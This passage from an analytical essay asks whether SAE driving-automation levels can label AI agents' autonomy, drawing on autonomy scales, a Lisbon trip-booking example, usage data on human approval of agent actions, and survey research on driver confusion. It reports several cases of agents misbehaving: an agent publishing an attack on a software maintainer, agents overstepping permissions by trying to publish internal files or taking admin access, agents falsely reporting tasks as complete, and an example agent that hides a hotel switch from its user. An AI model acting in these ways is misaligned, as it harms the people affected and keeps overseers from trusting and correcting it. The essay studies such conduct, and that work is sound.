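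Other schemes are based on the code that runs the agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much the AI model determines what the program does next. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. Over the next three levels, the model gains control over which of two paths to take, then which tool to run, then whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and this is the kind of agent they argue should not be developed.

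Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspect code without running it. They studied AutoGen, a popular software framework for building agents, and scored ten applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- the actions an agent can take
- the environment it works in
- how the developer has arranged the interactions among agents
- whether the agent consults a person
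- how well people can monitor it

Eight of the ten applications scored "higher" on actions, meaning their agents could run arbitrary code. Seven scored "higher" on human involvement, meaning their agents never consulted the user. GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine, yet always consulted the user, a combination that a single number would not show. The three researchers who scored the applications agreed fairly well overall but poorly on actions, because developers can add abilities through custom tools that are easy to miss.

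| Scheme | What it grades | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | Operator | Observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Dependence on the principal | Acts only as the principal dictates | Acts without oversight |
| Tan | Permission to change the system | Tunes settings | Redesigns the system |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Answer has no effect on the program | Writes and runs new code |
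| Cihon and colleagues | Five attributes of the code | Lower on each | Higher on each |

These schemes can rate the same agent very differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's example agent can execute code. An L2 version that writes and runs a short analysis while its user watches could be near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Even schemes about the same thing number their levels differently. Staufer and colleagues, for example, treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2.

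Levels for coding agents differ from driving levels in another way. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) puts an agent at Level 3 if it can carry out a defined goal, such as adding a caching layer, and at Level 4 if it can turn a broad mandate, such as keeping a payment service reliable, into goals of its own. The paper pairs each level with an SAE parallel, but an agent moves from Level 3 to Level 4 by deciding what goals to pursue, and J3016 does not cover such decisions.

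### Matching the parts of driving to an agent's work

The elements of J3016 fit an agent's task better than they fit writing. The table lists the nearest counterpart of each element and who has it under each of the five roles.

| Element of J3016 | Counterpart for an agent | Who has it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | Carrying out steps, such as clicking, sending and paying | Mostly the user at L1, both at L2, mostly the agent from L3 | Good |
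| Maneuver planning | Breaking the request into steps | The user at L1, both at L2, the agent from L3 | Good |
| Object and event detection and response | Noticing a changed price, a failed login or the agent's own mistake | The user at L1, both at L2, mostly the agent from L3 | Good |
| Fallback | Getting past a failure | The user at L1 and L2, both at L3 and L4, the agent at L5 | Fair |
| Minimal risk condition | Stopping with nothing half done | The roles don't settle it | Fair |
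| Operational design domain | The tools, accounts, sites and sums the agent may use | Set separately from the role | Very good |
| Strategic functions | The goal and its limits | The user, if the request is specific | Good |

**Carrying out the steps** is the easiest part of the driving levels to apply to agents. A payment stays a separate event, unlike edits to a shared paragraph, so a log can record whether the agent or the user clicked the button.

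**Watching for trouble** also has a real counterpart, because unplanned things happen during an errand, such as a fare going up or a website requiring a code. Someone has to notice them while the agent is working.

**Fallback**, the worst match for writing, works better for agents because an agent often hits an obvious obstacle and can ask for help. In Anthropic's sample of sessions with its coding agent, missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times the agent stopped itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a scale by Mirsky in which an L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, while an L3 agent must also recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. This handover closely resembles a Level 3 car's request to intervene.

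Tan identifies a counterpart to the minimal risk condition in software that rewrites itself. The system keeps an older, tested program in reserve and switches back to it if the new code fails. An agent that deals with the outside world may have no such clean state to return to, but it can at least stop before making a payment.

Of the concepts from driving automation, the **operational design domain** fits AI agents best. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) applies the term to agents that run equipment at large research facilities. A Level 3 agent there may work only with specified kinds of sample, energy ranges and limits of movement, and outside them it returns control to people. An office agent's domain could be one email account, three websites and a $200 budget. Software can enforce many of these limits, for example by running the agent in a container that stops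 it from altering the rest of the machine. However, permission to do a task doesn't show that an agent can do it well. If an agent has access to a tax account but wasn't designed to handle taxes, taxes are outside its domain.

For strategic functions, Tan compares the purpose of a software system to the destination of a car. The comparison holds when the user gives a specific goal, but someone still has to decide which functions count as strategic for each kind of task. An agent that books trips, for instance, spends nearly all its time on decisions that would fall to the passenger under J3016.

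### Booking a trip in five ways

Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to spend four nights in Lisbon in May and pay no more than $1,800 for flights and hotel. An AI agent can use a browser, her calendar and her payment card. The best combination costs $1,760, with flights at $1,040 and a hotel at $720. Before anyone has paid, the hotel's checkout page adds a $90 fee, which raises the total to $1,850. Another hotel, farther from the center, would cost $650 including fees.

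As an **operator**, she searches for flights herself. The agent suggests dates that fit her calendar, summarizes the baggage rules when she clicks a button, and fills in her name and address. She sees the fee, goes back to the list of hotels, and picks the cheaper one.

If she is a **collaborator**, the agent drafts a plan and she changes it. She assigns it the flights and handles the hotels herself because she cares about the neighborhood. Both put what they find on a shared page. She discovers the fee and asks the agent to look for cheaper flights while she compares hotels. At any point she can take over its browser window and finish the flight booking herself.

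As a **consultant**, she leaves both bookings to the agent. It asks early on whether she would rather have a direct flight or a central hotel. When the fee appears, it explains that the trip is now $50 over budget and asks what she would give up. She says she doesn't mind a longer walk, and the agent switches hotels. She can pause the agent or tell it to search again, but she can't take over the browser.

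As an **approver**, she tells the agent at the start to ask before it spends money. It finds the flights, runs into the fee, and switches to the cheaper hotel without telling her. Then it shows her a complete trip for $1,690 and asks permission to pay. She may never learn that a more central hotel was almost within her budget.

As an **observer**, she makes the request and goes to lunch. The agent switches hotels, pays $1,690 and sends her the confirmation. If she had opened the log in time, she could have switched the agent off, but she couldn't have told it that she was willing to pay another $50.

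She could end up with the same flights and hotel in all five cases, and the airline's confirmation email would look identical. A record of her role would add information that nobody could work out from the booking.

### Which SAE level each version gets

The questions that place a driving feature give a clear answer for only some of the five versions.

| Version | Nearest SAE level | Fit |
|---|---|---|
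| Operator | 0 | Good if the help is momentary, otherwise between 0 and 1 |
| Collaborator | 1, 2 or 3 | Poor. The answer differs from one part of the trip to another |
| Consultant | 3 | Between 3 and 4. She must be available, but can't take over |
| Approver | 3 or 4 | Depends on what happens if she doesn't answer |
| Observer | 4 | Good |

The operator's agent fills in a form and stops, so it belongs at Level 0 with automatic emergency braking, which also acts only briefly. If the agent kept a running total as she browsed, its help would be sustained, as Level 1 requires. But Level 1 also means automating either steering or speed control, and booking a trip doesn't divide into two corresponding tasks.

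The collaborator's version has no single level because she and the agent work in parallel. She books the hotel by hand while the agent searches for flights. The search resembles Level 2 if she monitors it, or Level 3 if she ignores it until the agent reports a problem. A driver and a driving system can't split a route this way because they share one car.

The consultant's version looks like Level 3, since the agent does the work and contacts her when it needs something. But a Level 3 user must be ready to drive, and the consultant has no way to take over. Most of the agent's questions also concern her preferences, not a failure, and J3016 has no level for a system that is working properly but asks which route its passenger prefers.

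The approver's version could be Level 3 or Level 4, depending on whether the agent can stop safely without her. Suppose she falls asleep before the agent asks for permission to pay. If it lets the reservations lapse, spends nothing and leaves her a note, it has reached something like a minimal risk condition without help, which fits Level 4. Her approval then resembles the remote assistant's advice that a bag in the road is empty. But if the agent has already bought the flights and is stuck at the hotel's login page, somebody has to step in, which makes it Level 3. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition of the approver doesn't specify which of these should happen. In AutoGen, as Cihon and colleagues describe it, a developer can make an agent ask for input after every step. Another setting determines whether it waits indefinitely for a reply or carries on after a delay, in which case the user's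 approval wasn't really required.

The observer's version fits Level 4 well. The agent handles every failure itself, within a domain limited to certain websites, one card and $1,800. It would reach Level 5 only if it could book any trip that a reasonably skilled person could.

L5 on the agent scale corresponds to Level 4 on the driving scale, and L4 may correspond to Level 3. A reader who knows the driving levels would expect a "Level 4" agent to work without her help, but it may need her to approve a payment.

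## Where an agent's actions differ from driving

The Lisbon traveler's recorded role would show how the developer meant her and her agent to share the work, but an airline with a disputed payment wants to know which of them made it. A car's design usually indicates fairly well who was steering, because driving is one task with one driver and one system. Agents' work differs from driving in its goals, its limits, what happens when it stops, how many participants it has and how often their roles change. Each difference makes the recorded role a less reliable guide to who acted.

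### Goals

A passenger names the destination and a good driver keeps to it, but an agent given a broad request has to decide what to aim for as it works. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes one result. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In early 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a post attacking him.

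The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He said he had not commissioned the post or read it before it went online.

By his account, the operator was an observer, and Shambaugh would correctly learn from a label with that role that the agent wrote the post. But the operator would also have been an observer if he had ordered an attack on Shambaugh and gone to bed. The label wouldn't show whether he ordered the attack, which is probably what Shambaugh would most want to know.

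The operator's instruction to "contribute to open-source projects" did give the agent a purpose, which a defender of the driving levels could compare to the one SAE International assumes a delivery fleet's dispatcher provides. But the instruction leaves far more open than a delivery order, and it doesn't call for attacking anyone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields perfectly but ignores its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. An agent can likewise pursue its stated goal while ignoring something its user would have insisted on if asked.

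In ordinary work, agents make a good share of the planning decisions, which are roughly the kind that J3016 leaves to the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, and Claude made the other 30%. People made only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

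### Bounds

A driving feature's operational design domain can list roads, speeds and weather because the feature only drives. A general agent's permitted actions are harder to list because the same action can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. For example, uploading code to a team's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public site leaks it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases from the company's own work. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose an account role with full administrative control. An automated check caught both. A person who asks for an upload is unlikely to think of forbidding publication, and whether that person was a consultant or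 an approver doesn't affect whether the agent had permission to publish.

The limits on the conditions in which a car can drive itself are less clear-cut than they seem, though. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, it keeps driving by using its map and the car ahead, and it prompts the user to take over only if the fading continues. The system itself determines when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Developers can also set firm limits for agents. Anthropic's check, for instance, is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords outside, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang would require developers to renew an agent's certificate whenever its tools or surroundings change.

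These measures probably set limits as clear as a car's for an agent with a narrow job, such as sorting invoices. But when a general agent has a browser and a payment card, a list of its tools shows what it could access, not what its user wanted it to do. Someone who receives a strange message from the agent would also need to see the user's request.

### Stopping safely

If the agent booking the Lisbon trip pays for nonrefundable flights and then stops at the hotel's login page, the woman has tickets but no hotel room. She would have been better off if the agent had either finished or never started. A passenger whose car pulls over is also stranded halfway, but can usually call another car.

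Cars don't always stop safely either. Under SAE International's standard, a minimal risk condition can be a stop in the car's current path, which may be a lane of traffic. After a rare, catastrophic failure, such as losing both main and backup power, a Level 4 car may stop wherever it is, which doesn't qualify as a minimal risk condition.

An agent can also arrange its work so that stopping partway does less harm, for instance by reserving both the flights and the hotel before it pays for either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider; drafting that email needs less control.

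Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions from other companies' use of Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the figure treats each action separately, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up from individually reversible actions. In Baum and colleagues' main example, an AI secretary handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. The leader could reschedule any one of them, but over several weeks the refusals could cut a student off from supervision, and switching the agent off wouldn't restore the lost time.

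A task that an agent leaves half-finished is also harder to notice than a car stopped on the shoulder. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported a task as complete when the computer's records showed it wasn't. Someone who discovers that a hotel room was never booked needs a list of the steps the agent did complete, and none of the roles provides that list.

### Several agents and several people

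Suppose the woman asks a general assistant to arrange the trip, and the assistant passes the flights to a specialized agent. The flight agent's user is the assistant, not the woman. If the assistant approves the payment, the flight agent's user has acted as an approver, even though no person approved anything.

In longer chains of agents, a misunderstanding at the top can also pass through every agent below without being questioned, because current AI models tend to carry out any request that their safety rules don't forbid. Tomašev and colleagues describe this with the term "zone of indifference", which in management theory means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. One person can also reliably oversee only a limited number of agents, which depends on the work, yet their formal role is the same whether they approve the actions of one agent or forty.

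Driving can involve several people too, and J3016 names each role. A dispatcher sends out a driverless vehicle, a remote assistant advises it, and a remote driver can take over the driving. The standard treats dispatching and remote assistance as separate functions even when one employee does both. A disclosure scheme for agents could also list each function separately.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital records for checking such roles. An ownership record ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it. A signed delegation record gives the agent particular permissions until a set time, and the owner can revoke them early if the agent misbehaves. Records like these would have shown whose agent had written about Shambaugh, which was his first question. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and its operator switched it among several AI models, so its name alone didn't identify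 a person or a model.

The records would still show who is responsible for an agent rather than who performed a given act. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, had a lot of human activity posing as AI. An owner could write an insulting post himself and publish it through his agent's account, and the ownership record would be the same.

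### Roles that change partway

The commuter's car changed levels during her drive. J3016 can describe this because a driver engages one feature after another, so a log of when each feature was on would cover the whole trip. An agent's log could likewise record the user's role beside every action, which would mostly solve the problem of levels that change during a task.

The log would have to be detailed, because roles can change quickly. A typical Claude Code session has about four exchanges, and each of the user's messages sets off about ten actions. In the product's "auto mode", an automated check reviews the actions so that the user doesn't have to. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also switch modes with a keystroke. A session could therefore include several roles, and recording only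 one would be wrong for part of it.

Permission can also come long before the action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. If one of those commands later deletes a file, the user approved that type of command, perhaps months earlier, but never saw this one. The user could fairly be called either its approver or its observer. Driving has no close equivalent, since a driver can't approve a lane change months in advance.

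A company can also change the user's role for many users at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and a notice in the product told customers about the change. Customers who had never changed their settings went from approving each action to approving very few. The label "Made with Claude Code" would have implied less human approval a week later than it did before the change.

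### Supervision as designed and as practiced

Even a log of roles records only what each person was supposed to do. Under J3016, a driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and inattentive drivers are a known problem at Level 2. For agents, the most detailed public figures on what users do come from Anthropic's studies of its own products. In the table, a "turn" runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

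| What Anthropic measured | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | All interactive Claude Code sessions, late September 2025 to early January 2026 | The median was about 45 seconds. The length that one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Sessions in which the user let every action run without approval | Claude Code users who joined after September 19, 2025 | About 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions, and over 40% by 750 sessions |
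| Turns that the user interrupted | The same users | 5% for people with around 10 sessions, and about 9% for more experienced users |
| Actions with some sign of human involvement | 998,481 actions by agents that other companies run on Claude | 73% |
| Requests to approve one action | Claude Code, figures published in August 2026 | Users approved 97% |
| Requests to approve a plan | Claude Code, figures published in August 2026 | Users rejected 39% |
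| Sessions that began with permission checks off | Claude Code, figures published in August 2026 | 25% |

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people stop watching as they grow used to the agent. But interruptions rise too, which Anthropic explains by saying that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone watched the 91% of turns that users didn't interrupt. In the data from other companies' agents, people were also less involved in harder work, with some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This may be because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one.

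These figures are limited because they cover one company's models, nearly half of the sampled actions in other companies' agents were software engineering, and Claude itself did much of the classifying. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer reviews an agent's work afterwards.

Anthropic tested approval more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

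The testers had none of their own files to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check its default. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. For disclosure, the important result is that 910 testers approved a dangerous command. In each case, a record that a person had approved the action would have been true, but very weak evidence that anyone had thought about it.

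The table also shows that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Part of this gap must exist because most single commands are harmless, but people still seem to supervise what an agent sets out to do much more closely than how it does it. J3016 leaves out who chose the destination, so a scale for agents that copied it would cover the supervision of single actions and omit the closer supervision of plans.

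Baum and colleagues think people should supervise agents mainly before and after the work. The user would set the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions for handing a decision back to her, then later inspect what it did and revise the instructions. By this standard, an observer who wrote careful limits and reads the logs every evening may supervise better than an approver who clicks "yes" all day, even though the five roles put the approver closer to the work.

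An agent's designed automation level does not guarantee how it will act. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted outside their intended bounds in July 2026.

### Who takes the blame

A role that exists mostly on paper can also be unfair to the person who holds it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. They have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

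Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped it in time, were off while Uber's system was driving. Press coverage soon centered on the safety driver, who had glanced down before the impact. The local police chief suggested early that Uber was probably not at fault, and when Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges. She may well have been careless, but her job was to watch through long uneventful stretches and then react within seconds, which people do badly.

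Certification can also push blame toward the operator. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, its autopilot had behaved as certified, because the rules required only that it give the pilots a specified time to take over. Officially, then, only the pilots could have failed. Autonomy certificates for agents could have the same effect, because an agent certified to ask for approval has done its job once it asks, however many requests the user has already seen that day. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, in which a chatbot recommends drugs that the patient shouldn't take and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to catch its mistakes.

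Limiting what an overseer can do doesn't necessarily shift responsibility to anyone else. In an experiment for *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible responses. The study tested a support system that restricted which responses they could choose. Participants held the AI and its developer just as responsible when the system restricted their choices as when it didn't.

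But operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way to know about the overdoses except from patients' reports of pain, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

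Even so, stating roles at least establishes who was meant to watch the agent. Otherwise, the user can say she thought the agent was checking, and the developer can say the user should have been. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical basis for stating roles. They argue that a driver has a duty to guard against collisions because she is the driver, and that a person who puts an agent to work has a similar duty because of her position. If the agent does harm, she must explain and justify how she set it up, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this being answerable, and distinguish it from deserving blame.

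On this view, MJ Rathbun's operator can't excuse himself by saying he only observed. He chose to let an agent publish things he hadn't read, and he has to explain why. Baum and colleagues attach conditions, though. The person has to really occupy the role, not just go through the motions. If nobody could oversee a system properly, people have a duty not to use it. The company that supplies the agent and the organization that appoints the overseer also have duties, so naming one overseer doesn't clear everyone else.

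An injured party can therefore use a role label to decide whom to ask first. But the label can't show whether that person had a fair chance to prevent the harm, which is the difference between a negligent approver and a moral crumple zone. A log could show some of that if it recorded how many requests the approver had already answered that day, what information each one included, and how long she had to decide.

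## How well the driving levels have informed the public

The fourth premise of the case for graded labels is that people understand the grades, since even an accurate label doesn't help people who misread it. The driving levels are the longest-running test of that premise. SAE International has published them since 2014, and they describe driving, which people do every day. The main thing a driver needs to learn from a level is whether she has to keep watching the road.

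### What drivers believe about Level 2

Drivers have to watch the road at Level 2, and many don't know it. The best-known survey appears in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by car insurers. The IIHS gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 systems, with no brand or explanation, and asked which behaviors would be safe while using them. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names.

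People were asked about five driving systems by name, all of which needed an attentive driver. Of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

The survey shows how much people infer from a system's name when they have no other information. It doesn't show that the levels confused anyone, because nobody told these drivers that the systems were Level 2. The IIHS found similar differences among owners, even though they have a manual and some experience. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Of the Cadillac Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable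 treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

With a level number, all three groups would have received the same instruction. The IIHS suspects that design and marketing caused part of the difference between the groups. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The groups also differed in age and sex, which may explain some of the gap.

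In a 2018 survey by the motoring association AAA, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems' Ability* (2018). In a later AAA survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, the figure was 22%. The drop may not show progress, because the later figure is for driving "without any supervision", a stricter description. Nearly one in ten drivers in the later survey also believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep.

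Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) tested the effect of a system's description, rather than its name, on 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. They showed the drivers a Cadillac with Super Cruise and found that the description affected what the drivers thought the system could do. The foundation concluded that information for consumers must be technically accurate and give enough weight to a system's limits.

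Recent surveys measure attitudes more than understanding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that American drivers increasingly preferred Level 2, trusted it more and thought it safer, but a driver can trust Level 2 and still be wrong about what it requires of her. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey on Level 3 in 17 countries, acknowledges that its respondents may have expressed a general attitude to new technology rather than a precise judgment of Level 3.

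Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as bigger risks than mechanical problems. The ranking is based on their opinions rather than on crash counts.

A level describes what a feature is designed to do, not whether it is on, so no level could have prevented the driver's immediate mistake in a 2026 crash. *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (Smith, 2026) describes how Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, drove into oncoming traffic after years of using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. He believed the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone, but it was off. He would have had to watch the road even if it had been on.

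The IIHS had seen a milder version of this in 2019, when it showed 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard display in a Mercedes-Benz with Level 2 features. Most of them, including those with some training, struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't detected a car ahead because it was still out of range. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, conclude that the SAE levels "do little to help drivers better understand their responsibilities" and at best serve legal or manufacturers' purposes. They want the car to adjust its automation continuously, depending on the driver's state and the surroundings.

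### A direct test of the definitions

This leaves open whether people would understand the levels if they saw them. Researchers at the MIT AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports tested this in July 2018 with an online survey of 292 drivers, which Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues describe in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. The researchers gave 111 of the drivers SAE's names and definitions and wrote a plainer set for the other 181.

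Participants read definitions of six kinds of automation and, for each one, ticked the tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left empty, up to four per definition. With the definition in front of them, they averaged 2.77, only modestly better than the 2 expected from random guessing.

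| SAE level and name | Plainer name | Mean score with the plainer version | Which version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | 3.05 | SAE's |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | 3.52 | The plainer one |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.53 | The plainer one |
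| 4, High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | SAE's |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

Plainer language did better in two cases and worse in two. One of the better results means little, because a test vehicle with a professional supervisor isn't the same as a Level 3 feature. The score of 1.62 is worse than coin flipping. Perhaps people counted the driving they would do off the highway, where the feature doesn't work, or would rather watch the road regardless of the definition.

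The sample was small and its average age was over 60, so the exact scores may not hold for drivers in general. These drivers were best at telling the extremes apart and worst at the levels in between. Seppelt and colleagues suggest replacing the six levels with two words for the public, "driving" and "riding". The confusion about the middle levels is awkward for anyone designing a graded label for AI, because a yes-or-no label already separates the extremes and the reason for adding grades is to describe what lies between them.

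Even the people who write the surveys have trouble with the terms. In 2021 the market research firm J.D. Power and MIT asked people which of seven definitions best matched a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reported the result. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), a reply published eleven days later, called the question nonsense. The researchers had marked answers correct if they matched Levels 4 and 5 and wrong if they roughly matched Levels 0 to 3. But a Level 3 feature also does all the driving while it is on, so the researchers' line between right and wrong answers differed from SAE's.

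J.D. Power's survey of 4,000 American car owners the next year is harder to dismiss because it looked at the words people used. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022) reports that owners used the same three terms, "assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous", to describe both Level 2 and Level 3.

### A standard for engineers

A defender of J3016 could argue that it was never meant to inform drivers. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told SAE International's magazine in 2021 that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". She said "you sort of have to be a geek" to follow how its internal definitions fit together.

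SAE published a simplified chart for the public, which Wendling thought did a pretty good job. The committee had changed it two or three times by then. Its designers could show steering and speed control but found no correct way to draw object and event detection and response, and Wendling said she would welcome ideas. She expected that the new-car window sticker would eventually carry some kind of icon instead.

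This was a serious gap, because what separates Level 2 from Level 3 is who watches the road. An icon wouldn't necessarily close it, because people who recognized the icon would still have to learn somewhere else what they had to do.

The interview shows how easily people confuse the terms, even the two editors of SAE's own publications who conducted it. In one question, they treated driver-assistance systems, which need a driver, as the same thing as automated driving systems, which do the driving. In another, they asked whether the driver of a car with Super Cruise was the "fallback-ready user". Wendling explained that the term applies only at Level 3. Super Cruise is Level 2 and doesn't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

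### Level 2+

Carmakers and suppliers have added their own grade, "Level 2+", for systems that do much more than keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead but still need a driver to supervise. Some also use "L2++", as in *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (Partridge, 2026).

Wendling rejects all such terms. "There are no in-betweens!" she said. The person in the driver's seat either has to pay attention or doesn't, and a maker can't claim that its car does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up". She thinks that marketers will manipulate names but engineers know the difference, and that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability.

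She is right about the driver's duty. But Level 2 now covers both a car that follows its lane on a freeway and one that drives across a city and turns at intersections. Smith reports that Rivian is preparing a system of the second kind, which will let drivers take their hands off the wheel but will still be Level 2. Buyers reasonably want to know which kind they are getting, and they can't learn that from the official number.

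Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes an official definition of the unofficial term "Level 2+" in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024). A Level 2 feature would become Level 2+ if it can change roads at an intersection or interchange. A feature that only changes lanes on the same road would still be Level 2. Koopman wants governments to regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3, because drivers pay less attention as the car gets better at driving. After a car has made 100 difficult left turns correctly, its driver may not be ready to stop it if it pulls out in front of traffic on the next one.

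Koopman's line is simple enough for a law, but the plus sign could do harm on a label for buyers. Buyers would see that the car does more, while their duty to watch stays the same and becomes harder to perform. Two short statements would be clearer, one that the driver must always watch and another that the car can turn at intersections. If AI labels use numbered grades, AI sellers will probably invent a "3+" for the same commercial reason.

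### Who is steering the stuck car

The number can also depend on something a passenger can't see. Wendling's example is a driverless vehicle that has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane to get past a double-parked car, so it signals a person in the fleet's operations center. If the system relies on that person to drive around the car remotely, using the vehicle's cameras and a joystick, it is Level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the vehicle does the driving itself, it is Level 4.

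J3016 doesn't count advice as driving, but the two could feel identical to someone in the back seat, because in both cases the vehicle waits, pulls out and drives on.

"Level 4" means that nobody, including the passenger, has to be ready to drive. She can't learn from it whether a person helped on this trip, how often that happens, how many vehicles that person looks after at once, or whether the vehicle can reach her address. "Level 3" could mislead her more seriously. It means that somebody must be ready to take over, but the level is the same whether that is the person in the driver's seat, as in an ordinary car, or a stranger with a joystick, as in this vehicle.

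### Critics and replies

The most severe criticism is that the levels describe an impossible job. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) begins with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. Tesla responded that Huang knew Autopilot wasn't perfect and that the crash could have happened only if he wasn't paying attention.

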